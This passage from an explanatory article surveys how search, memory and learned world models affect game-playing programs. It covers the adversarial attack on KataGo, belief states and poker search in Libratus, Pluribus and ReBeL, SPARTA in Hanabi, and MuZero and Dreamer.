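Ken Thompson measured a gain of roughly 200 points per ply with Belle, which works out to nearly the same number. With good move ordering and 30 moves per position, an extra ply multiplies the work of an alpha-beta search by about 5.5, or nearly two and a half doublings, so each doubling adds about 82 points. The close match is probably a coincidence, since the programs and rating scales are so different, but both results show that a steady gain in strength takes exponentially more computation.

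More search can't fully replace a good network. Braun also trained a network about 13 times smaller to imitate the full one. With 100,000 simulations per move, the smaller network reached 2,873, slightly less than the full network reached with 1,000 simulations.

Search also strengthens networks trained with methods other than AlphaZero's standard one. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such method, KLENT, and tests it in 9 × 9 Go. With an off-the-shelf tree search added after training, the networks got stronger as the number of simulations rose. Search has also helped in poker and the cooperative card game Hanabi, although hidden cards make it more complicated.

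A developer can also use the computation for more training instead of more search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. On the largest board, Jones varied the size of the search tree from 1 position to 512.

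Each tenfold increase in training made up for about a 15-fold cut in computation during play, so a hundredfold increase would make up for about a 225-fold cut. This held until the search tree had shrunk to a single position and the player was no longer looking ahead.

Jones had expected play to require much less computation than training, and explains that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might come up. Most of that training is of no use in any particular game. But training happens only once, and the program has to search again on every move.

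Whether longer training or more search takes less total computing time therefore depends on how much the program will play. Suppose a network took three hours to train and needs one second of search per move. Training it ten times as long adds 27 hours and saves 14/15 of a second per move. The extra training time is recovered after about 104,000 moves, which is a lot for one person's hobby program but very little for a popular website.

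We don't know whether this exchange rate holds in larger games. A 9 × 9 Hex board is small enough for existing programs to play perfectly, and Jones's networks could match them. In a harder game, a network of reasonable size might stop improving long before it could do without search.

### The attack on KataGo

All these tests measure average strength against ordinary opponents. Opponents that look for a specific weakness are a harder test, and in Go, search has only partly protected the network against them.

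Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, against a fixed copy of KataGo, with the sole aim of beating it. The adversary ran KataGo's network during its own search to predict the replies, so it was a predictive player with an unusually good model of its opponent.

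The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the protected version, and it exposed a deeper problem. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

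Without search, KataGo lost every game to this attack. With 4,096 visits (roughly the same as simulations) per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97% of games. It lost 82% with a million visits and 72% with ten million, although each of these two figures comes from only 50 games. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes a program more robust but "will not produce fully robust agents on its own".

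The adversary loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that should let a human professional beat anyone.

KataGo's search has an exact model of the rules, so its failure must come from the network, which supplies the value at the end of every line. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe in all of them, averaging thousands of these values doesn't correct the error. TD-Gammon could tolerate errors that were nearly the same for every move, but KataGo has to distinguish a line that loses the ring from one that saves it, and its network rates both as winning.

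The network also determines which lines the search examines. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.001 to the one move that would save the ring, and the best move found so far has an average value of 0.5. With c = 1 and a starting value of 0 for untried moves, the program needs about 250,000 visits before it first tries the saving move. At a probability of 0.0001, it needs about 25 million.

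KataGo's developers began training the network on ring positions in December 2022, and by May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved network, and the adversary began winning again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a different type of network. KataGo's network mostly combines information from neighboring points, and KataGo's developer suspected that this made it bad at judging large groups.

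The table shows how often new attackers won. The first two rows are from Wang and colleagues. The others are from Tseng and colleagues, except the December 2023 figure at 65,536 visits, which is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Attacker's wins with less search | Attacker's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, not trained on rings | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
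| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | | 78% at 65,536 |

More search helped in every case where the researchers tested two search budgets, and it almost eliminated one attacker's wins. But no defense withstood every new attacker, even with far more search than KataGo needs to beat professionals. The vision transformer result also shows that KataGo's type of network isn't the main cause of the vulnerability.

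Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter certain positions. KataGo's search has the same gap because it predicts the opponent's moves with KataGo's own network, and the adversary plays differently from KataGo.

Learning to defend against any single known attack takes fairly little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In the nine-round experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The defended networks also generalized poorly from one ring to the next, although human players find the different versions of the attack much alike and about equally easy to stop.

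## What changes when part of the game is hidden?

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board, so a good enough rule could in principle pick the right move from the current position alone. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and the screen in an adventure game rarely shows what is behind a door. Two different states can then look the same, and a strictly reactive player has to treat them alike even when they need different moves.

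Take a corridor with a sign at the start. The sign reads "left" or "right" with equal probability, and a treasure lies in that direction at a junction ten steps further on. The other direction leads to a pit. The player can't see the sign from the junction. If a strictly reactive player turns left there with probability p, its chance of finding the treasure is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. A player that remembers the word on the sign succeeds every time. DQN's four frames wouldn't be enough, because the sign has left the picture by then.

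Look-ahead can't replace memory here. Even with an exact model of the game, a player that has forgotten the sign can only work out that each turn leads to the treasure half the time. It could plan the whole route at the sign, but then it would have to remember the plan.

A player without memory can sometimes store information in the game itself. If the corridor is two squares wide, the player can walk on the left side when the sign says left and on the right side otherwise. At the junction, it turns toward the side it is on. This rule uses only the current picture and always succeeds. *Learning Policies with External Memory* studies players that learn to do something similar by leaving marks they can read later.

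### How badly can a memoryless player do?

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) answers this with an even smaller example, which amounts to two identical-looking rooms with two buttons each. In the first room, button A adds a point and takes the player to the second room, while B subtracts a point and leaves the player in place. In the second room, B adds a point and takes the player back to the first room, while A subtracts a point and leaves the player in place.

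A player that always presses A earns at most one point before it gets stuck in the second room, where it loses a point on every move. The table compares it with three other players. The last column shows the sum of all the points, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Player | Average per move in the long run | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always presses the same button | −1 | −8 at best |
| Presses A or B at random | 0 | 0 |
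| Alternates between A and B | +1 | 8 at worst |
| Sees which room it is in | +1 | 10 |

In this game, unlike a fully visible one, the best memoryless rule has to be random, and a player that remembers its last button press does far better still. Singh and colleagues prove that both gaps can be arbitrarily large, but only because the example's points can be set to any size. The long-run averages are more informative. On a scale from −1 to +1, always pressing the same button averages −1, while remembering one button press allows an average of +1.

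Randomness helps because it gets the player out of loops. Kaelbling's (1996) survey of trial-and-error learning gives the example of a robot looking for a printer in an office building where different places look alike. On average, any memoryless rule without randomness takes infinitely many steps. A random rule eventually reaches the printer, but McCallum points out that it turns into an aimless walk when many places look alike. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a hall 21 squares long, with the printer at one end. If it moves left or right at random and turns back at the wall, it needs 300 steps on average. A robot that remembers which way it is going walks to one end and, if the printer isn't there, to the other, which takes 20 steps on average.

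The best memoryless rule is also hard to find. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve 3SAT quickly. A guessing game shows why. One clause of a 3SAT problem is chosen in secret, and the player sees its three variables one at a time and calls each true or false. The player wins if at least one answer makes the clause true. A memoryless player without randomness always gives the same answer for the same variable, so its rule assigns true or false to every variable. It wins every time only if that assignment satisfies all the clauses.

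In a fully visible game, a program that knows the values of the next states can choose the best move in each state separately. When part of the game is hidden, different states can look the same, so the program has to use one reaction for all of them, and changing it to work better in one state may make it work worse in another. Letting the program choose moves at random doesn't make the best rule easier to find in general. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, prove that finding the best random rule is NP-hard even for a player that sees nothing and uses the same probabilities on every move.

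These results describe the worst case. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many tasks where part of the state is hidden.

### Pong on a flickering screen

Most Atari games hide very little. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, looked through the 49 games that DQN had played and found none in which the last four frames left out anything important. To test memory, they blanked each frame with 50% probability.

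A player needs at least two visible frames to tell which way the ball in Pong is moving. If each frame independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, a player given four frames sees fewer than two of them 31% of the time. With ten frames, this happens about 1% of the time.

Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent layer that OpenAI Five later used, and gave the network one frame at a time. The network learned to combine each frame with information it had kept from earlier ones, and some of its units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a wall. In flickering Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, the recurrent player averaged 12.1 and DQN averaged −9.9.

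Pong was the only one of ten flickering games in which the recurrent player was clearly better. In Beam Rider it was clearly worse, scoring 618 points against the non-recurrent player's 1,686. The recurrent network did adapt better when both networks trained on normal screens and then played on flickering ones. Both did much worse than before, but the recurrent one kept more of its score.

This experiment is weak evidence about whether memory is useful, because both players had some. One was a recurrent network trained on stretches of only ten steps, and the other used a stack of recent frames. In the corridor, a stack of frames fails once the walk is longer than the stack, but a recurrent network can in principle keep the word on the sign for as long as it needs to. Hausknecht and Stone cite Bram Bakker, who showed in 2001 that an LSTM could solve a corridor task of this kind.

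### What is worth remembering?

A player doesn't have to remember everything it has seen. It can keep a *belief state*, which gives the probability of each state that it might be in. Suppose that the sign in the corridor has faded, so that the player reads it correctly only 85% of the time. Before looking, the player gives "left" a probability of 0.5. If it reads "left", it applies Bayes' rule:

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

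A second reading of "left" raises the probability to 0.97. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses the same figures for a sensor that reports which of two rooms an object is in, and points out that the resulting probabilities are all the player needs to remember. If the hidden state can change between observations, the player also needs a model to update those probabilities, so keeping an exact belief state takes some prediction even for a player that never looks ahead to choose a move.

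A single player can get the best average result by choosing moves from the belief state alone, with no other record of the past. The game can therefore be treated as a fully visible one whose states are beliefs, and a fixed rule that assigns a move to each belief can again be perfect. That rule is usually much harder to work out because there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

Look-ahead over beliefs can also show when it is worth gathering more information. After one reading of the faded sign, the player has an 85% chance of turning the right way. A second reading alone doesn't improve that, because the player keeps its choice if the readings agree and has even chances if they disagree. A third reading to settle disagreements raises the chance to 94%. If each reading takes a little time, a player that considers only one more reading will stop after the first, while a player that considers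 two more will continue.

### Why ordinary look-ahead fails in poker

An opponent makes beliefs much harder to use. What a bet reveals about a player's cards depends on how that player bets with other cards, and a good opponent takes this into account.

Suppose there is $100 in the pot. Player 1 has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and can bet $100 or check, which ends the hand and gives the pot to the better cards. Player 2 can call the bet or fold. Assume that Player 2 knows Player 1's strategy but not the cards:

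| Player 1 bets the worthless hand | Player 2's best reply | Strong hand earns | Worthless hand earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Half of the time | Either | $100 or $200 | $50 or −$50 | $75 |
| Always | Call | $200 | −$100 | $50 |

Betting the strong hand is worth $100 if Player 1 never bluffs and $200 if Player 1 always does, even though the cards, the pot and the bet are the same. The only difference is what Player 1 would have done with the other hand. In chess, the value of a move never depends on what the player would have done in another position.

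Minimax works out each branch of a game separately, so it can't find the right amount of bluffing. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) explains that a poker player has to balance a strategy across all possible hands. If a player bets every good hand and only calls with bad ones, opponents can easily tell which kind of hand the player has.

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the problem using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. The best strategy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three moves have an average value of 0. A one-ply search that uses these values cannot find the 40–40–20 mix because the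 moves are tied. If it breaks the tie by always playing rock, the opponent can win by always playing paper. Even choosing each move a third of the time loses, on average, a third of a point per game to someone who always plays rock.

A poker program doesn't have to look ahead during the game, because a table can store the probability of choosing each action for every hand and betting sequence. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta computed a nearly perfect strategy of this kind for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Versions in which players choose how much to bet are far too large for such a table.

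### How Libratus, Pluribus and ReBeL search anyway

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) recounts that, until recently, search with value estimates worked only in games without hidden information. In 2017, two programs, DeepStack and Libratus, used search to beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em poker. Schmid helped build DeepStack, and Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus.

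Libratus starts with a *blueprint*, a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. Later in the hand, when fewer continuations remain, it works out a more detailed strategy for the rest. To avoid adding weaknesses, the calculation can let the imagined opponent, whatever cards it holds, choose the result it would have got against the blueprint instead of facing the new strategy. If the opponent never does better by facing the new strategy, that strategy is no easier to exploit than the blueprint. According to Brown and colleagues, though, every competitive program of this period used search without such a guarantee for at least part of its play.

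Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, beat professionals at six-player poker. Its search stops before the end of the hand. At that point, it lets each player choose among several ready-made strategies for the rest of the hand, instead of giving the position one fixed value. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's strategies might be always rock, always paper and always scissors. If a program planned to play only rock, the opponent could choose always paper, so the search would lead the program back toward the 40–40–20 mix.

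ReBeL, a program Brown and colleagues developed at Facebook, comes closest to AlphaZero's method. It turns poker into a game without hidden information. Suppose that two players each get one of 52 cards, which only a referee can see. On each turn, a player announces the probability that it would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of both players' cards.

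This game is strategically the same as the original if both players know each other's strategies. Its state is a *public belief state*, which consists of the betting so far and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action. Garrido-Merchán notes that a value network needs these beliefs as input because the betting alone doesn't determine what a position is worth.

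ReBeL can't search every possible set of 156 probabilities, so it starts with some strategy for both players and improves it repeatedly. Each time, it checks which actions would have done better for each hand and gives them more probability. A network estimates the values at the depth limit, and does so again whenever the strategies change, because the beliefs change with them. The average of all these strategies approaches an *equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. As in AlphaZero, the search results are then used to train the network.

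ReBeL also has to avoid relying too heavily on its estimate of what its opponent just did. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, it might calculate that the first player chooses rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99%. The best reply to those exact odds is to play paper every time, but an opponent who knows this can win with scissors. ReBeL therefore stops its calculation at a random step and assumes the players are using the strategies from that step. Its replies may look one-sided in any single game, but they average out to the right mix.

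ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a top professional, by an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Libratus had beaten Kim by only 0.029, but luck affects the results so much that the difference isn't clear evidence that ReBeL is stronger.

These matches don't show how much of the strength came from search. A better test is Modicum, a 2018 program by Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos that ran on an ordinary desktop computer. Its blueprint alone lost to two earlier champion programs, Slumbot and BabyTartanian8. With search, it beat Slumbot by 0.011 big blinds per hand and BabyTartanian8 by 0.006. In a 2024 talk, Brown said that letting a poker program search for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Nobody trained a poker model that large, so this must be an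 extrapolation.

ReBeL works well in poker because each player has a manageable number of possible hands. In Recon Chess, where players can't see most of the opponent's moves, there are far too many possible situations for ReBeL to handle. Its guarantees also cover only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

### The same Hanabi players with and without search

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one for each color, numbered from 1 to 5, for a perfect score of 25. Players can only tell each other about cards by using a limited supply of hints, so they also look for meaning in their partners' actions.

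*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) added a search method called SPARTA to several existing Hanabi players. In the simpler version, both players agree on a policy, called the blueprint, and only one of them searches. That player keeps track of the hands it might be holding and rules out any that would have led its partner to act differently. Before each move, it samples from the remaining hands, tries each possible action and simulates the rest of the game many times using the blueprint, much as TD-Gammon did in its rollouts. It departs from the blueprint only if another action scores, on average, at least 0.05 points more than the blueprint's choice.

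The table gives the average scores in two-player games, with the share of perfect scores in brackets. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote, while the other two are neural networks.

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| DQN-style network | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
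| SAD, the best earlier player | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

When one player searches, SmartBot loses 61% fewer points and SAD 49% fewer. SmartBot with one searching player also outscores SAD without search, previously the best Hanabi player. The real improvement is probably somewhat greater than these percentages, because some shuffles of the deck make a perfect score impossible.

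The gain comes from exact beliefs and look-ahead together, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Adding memory doesn't explain the gain, because the blueprints already base their moves on earlier hints and plays. Lerer and colleagues also prove that their search can't lower the average score, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of simulated games grows. Running 100 times as many simulations cuts the upper limit on this error to a tenth.

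Search takes much more computation when both players do it, because a player who searches may no longer follow the blueprint. The partner has to repeat the search for every hand the first player might have held to understand the move, and there can be nearly 10 million such hands. SPARTA often delays this repeated search until later hints have reduced the number. Even so, a game with SmartBot as the blueprint takes about 90 hours of processor time, compared with two hours when only one player searches.

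A newer method briefly retrains the network on the current situation during the game, instead of trying each action in turn. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that this beats SPARTA, most clearly in a harder version of Hanabi with only two hints. In the ordinary game, the blueprints leave little room for improvement. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists record average scores of 24.62 for two players and 24.83 to 24.96 for three to five, all achieved by adding search.

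All of these searches depend on knowing how the partner will play. When Lerer and colleagues had both players search, each assuming the other was following the blueprint, the players misread each other's moves and scored poorly. Someone playing with a stranger has the same problem, and SPARTA has no way to work out a partner's habits during the game.

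## How can a program predict a game whose rules it was never given?

A program can learn a model of the game from play. It records each observation, the action it took and the result, then trains a neural network to predict the result from the observation and the action. All the searches described so far, from Deep Blue's to SPARTA's, used the actual rules of the game to compute each new state. A learned model sometimes predicts the wrong state, and when a search looks several steps ahead, that error can carry into later predictions because each one builds on the last.

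A program can try to predict the next screen, but an Atari screen has more than 30,000 pixels, and most of them make no difference to the best move. Programs that tried to predict every pixel used much of their capacity on scenery, and for years they scored lower than model-free programs such as DQN.

### What MuZero predicts

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero, a DeepMind program that predicts only what its search needs. It has three functions, all of them neural networks:

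- h turns the recent observations into an *internal state*, which is a large set of numbers.
- g takes an internal state and a possible move, and predicts the reward and the next internal state.
- f takes an internal state and gives a probability for each move and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

MuZero runs h once on the current board or screen. It then does a Monte Carlo tree search much like AlphaZero's, except that it applies g wherever AlphaZero would apply the rules.

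The internal state doesn't have to resemble the screen. In the three-square corridor from the explanation of DQN, moving right from square 3 earns a point. If the walls showed a moving pattern, a program that predicts screens would have to predict the pattern too, but MuZero could use a single number, the number of moves to the exit. For square 1, h would give 3. Applying g to 3 and "right" would give 2 and a reward of 0, and f would turn 3 into "go right" and a value of 0.81. Nobody tells the program to count squares, and any other internal state would work if it led to correct predictions of rewards, values and moves.

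MuZero therefore falls somewhere between forecasting the result and forecasting the board. People may not be able to read a future board from its internal states, but it is a predictive player because it computes a separate internal state for each line of play and compares them before it moves.

To train the three functions, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes the first position with h, and applies g five times using the moves that it actually made. At each step it compares its predictions with three targets. The predicted reward should match the reward that followed. In board games, the other two targets are the same as AlphaGo Zero's: the search's visit shares and the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the target for the value is

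z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν,

where the u's are the rewards over the next n steps and ν is the search's own estimate of what comes after them.

MuZero does get some information from the rules, namely which moves are legal in the current position and who won. It has no such information inside the search, where AlphaZero uses the rules to work out new positions, list the legal moves and recognize the end of the game. MuZero's search can even continue past checkmate. Searching without the rules does little harm, because the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur, and it is trained to keep predicting the same value once a game is over. In chess, h receives the last 100 board positions, because the program couldn't predict some draws without that history.

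### MuZero in Go, chess and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a somewhat smaller network. Its Go model was trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but with up to 10 seconds per move, MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero did with the exact rules.

The next table compares MuZero with two model-free programs, R2D2 and LASER, on the usual 57 Atari games. A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches a human tester. MuZero Reanalyze learns more from each game by searching old positions again with the latest network.

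| Player | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. The advantage is clearer with less data. With 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, MuZero Reanalyze's median score was 70% higher than LASER's. But MuZero still scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. A model learned from play can't predict a reward that the program has never come across, so the program still has to explore.

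Search during play helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Its Atari scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then leveled off, and it also did well when it followed its policy without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model is less accurate for Atari games. They also suggest that by the end of training the policy had learned most of what the search could find.

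A test on Ms. Pac-Man supports the second explanation. The researchers trained a similar network with an update like DQN's instead of with search, and it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. The comparison is imperfect because they tested MuZero with search and this network without it. But search during play adds so little in Atari that most of the difference probably comes from training.

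### Dreamer uses its forecasts only in training

If most of the benefit comes from training, a program might not need to search during play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents one such program, DreamerV3. It consists of a world model, a *critic* that estimates values, and an *actor*, which is its policy.

Dreamer's world model compresses each screen into an internal state and has a recurrent network for memory. It predicts the next internal state, the reward, and whether the game continues. Unlike MuZero's model, it also learns to reconstruct the screen. In tests on 14 tasks, Dreamer's performance depended more on learning to reconstruct screens than on learning to predict rewards and values. One likely reason is that rewards can be rare, while every screen provides something to learn from.

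The actor learns from imagined play. Training starts from a moment in a recorded game, lets the actor choose a move, uses the world model to predict what follows, and repeats this for about 16 steps. The imagined run then gets the score

R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹⁵r₁₆ + γ¹⁶v,

where the r's are predicted rewards, v is the critic's estimate for everything after the last step, and γ is 0.997. (Dreamer actually averages this with versions that switch to the critic's estimate earlier.) Suppose the critic gave the starting point a value of 0.5. If a run that begins by chopping a tree scores 0.8, training makes chopping more likely there. If a run that begins by walking away scores 0.4, walking away becomes less likely.

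When Dreamer plays the real game, the actor chooses each move "without lookahead planning". The actor still needs the world model's internal state as input, but the program no longer predicts where its moves would lead. During play, Dreamer is therefore a reactive player with memory, although its skill comes from prediction.

Zhu likewise separates planning with a world model at the moment of choice from using it to produce simulated experience for training. A game player can do either, both or neither:

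| Player | Uses forecasts in training | Uses forecasts to choose a move |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | No | No |
| Atari planner with a simulator | No training | Yes |
| Dreamer | Yes | No |
| MuZero | Yes | Yes |

Imagined practice can greatly reduce the real play a program needs, since the program can try many moves from the same recorded moment. On a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and similar places, DreamerV3 did better after 100 million frames than two earlier model-free players after a billion. Its designers note that those players weren't built to learn from little data.

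### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft became a standard test for such programs because finding a diamond takes many steps in the right order. The player has to collect wood to make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, and use that to mine iron, which must be smelted to make the iron pickaxe that can mine a diamond. Each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world. People who know the game need about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

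DreamerV3 was the first program to learn this from scratch, without human examples or a series of easier training tasks. It received rewards for 12 items along the way. All the copies that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. Training took nine days on one graphics processor. OpenAI's earlier program VPT, which started from recordings of human play, needed 720 processors for nine days.

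Dreamer's imagined runs lasted 16 steps, or only 0.8 seconds at Minecraft's 20 steps per second, so the world model never predicted a whole route to a diamond. As in DQN, learning had to pass information about distant rewards back through the values of earlier moments, a little at a time.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) required their next version, Dreamer 4, to learn entirely from recordings, without playing the game until the final test. Learning from recordings matters for robots, which can do damage while they learn by trial and error. The recordings were 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, including every key press and mouse movement. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players, and finally improved its policy in imagined play.

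| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play used | None | 2,541 hours |
| Its own play in training | Up to 100 million steps | None |
| Controls | Simplified actions, easier block breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
| Length of a game | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Diamonds | Every trained copy found at least one | Found in 0.7% of 1,000 games |

The last row doesn't show that Dreamer 4 is worse, because DreamerV3's result counts copies that found a diamond at any time in training, while Dreamer 4's counts successful games after training. DreamerV3 also played an easier version of the game. In normal Minecraft, a player has to hold a button down for a while to break a block, which is hard for a policy that draws each action at random.

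Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of its games and an iron pickaxe in 29%. The best imitator in the main comparison, which started from Google's Gemma 3 model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. VPT's version without trial-and-error learning rarely got past wooden sticks, despite training on 270,000 hours of YouTube video. The world model doesn't explain the whole gap, since a newer imitator trained only on the contractors' recordings also did better than VPT. A fairer test compares Dreamer 4 before and after its imagined practice, which made it faster and more successful, especially with the hardest items.

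The diamond result is still only modest evidence of long-range planning. Dreamer 4 succeeded in seven of 1,000 hour-long games, far fewer than an experienced person would. It also received the intermediate tasks in the right order, so it didn't have to work out that it needed an iron pickaxe.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, and one mistake spoils everything after it. If the mistakes are independent, a 50-step forecast is wholly right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The table shows other lengths, and a model with a tenth as many errors:

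| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 16 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 72% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 67% |

Deep Blue didn't have this problem. It could follow some lines for 30 plies and still have exactly the right position at the end, so only its evaluation of that position could be wrong.

A learned model's calculation can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. After one mistake, the model has to continue from a situation that may never occur in the real game, so further mistakes become more likely. When a person played inside Oasis, a learned model of Minecraft, and placed a few blocks, it soon filled in large structures that nobody had built. But many mistakes, such as predicting the wrong clouds, don't matter because the forecast can still lead to the right move.

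MuZero and Dreamer limit the damage from prediction errors by forecasting only a short way ahead and using a value estimate for the rest of the game. A program that plans during play can also carry out only the first few moves of its plan, then look at the real screen and plan again. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the earlier frames it predicts from, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in its own output. In one test, a person tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, inside each model and could complete 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in the better version of Oasis.

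A forecast can also go wrong because the model no longer has information from earlier in the game. Dreamer 4's model takes in only the last 9.6 seconds, so it may not correctly restore a place that has been out of sight for longer. *PokéWorld* (Hwang, Shin and Park, 2026) studies this problem over hours of play in Pokémon Emerald, where the player's choice of a first Pokémon affects what appears much later. It found that video models with standard training fail to keep track of such facts. Its method carries the model's internal state through entire recorded games during training. It also has the model continue from two histories that should lead to different events.

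### Where MuZero's model goes wrong

Like minimax, a search with a learned model can go wrong by picking out extreme scores. Suppose 1,000 possible plans are all worth 0, and the model rates 990 of them correctly and the other ten at +1. A search that examines every plan will pick one of those ten, even though the model is right about 99% of the plans.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how serious this is in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 80 copies of MuZero on three fairly simple games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of moves with the rewards the game actually gave.

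The model was very accurate one or two steps ahead, but its errors grew with the length of the forecast, even when MuZero made its usual moves. The errors were larger for sequences of moves that MuZero rarely played. In the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same program learned later. This is a serious weakness in a planner, because the search can miss a better way of playing if the model undervalues it.

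The researchers then tested how well the model supports planning without the program's other parts. They gave every move the same initial probability and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. It worked somewhat in the pole game, but much less well than the same search with the real rules. When the learned policy guided the search again, planning beat the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft games, but not in Breakout.

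The policy therefore seems to direct the search toward promising moves, as in AlphaZero, and also to keep it among familiar moves, where the model is more reliable. He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model helps less by discovering new plans than by giving the program a better way to represent values and policies.

This test was harsher than normal play, because the complete MuZero has a value network and did clearly better with search than without it in all three games. The result also may not apply to Go, where MuZero gained from searches a hundred times longer than those in its training. But it weakens the common argument that predictive players can work out what to do in new situations, because a learned model's forecasts may be least reliable there.

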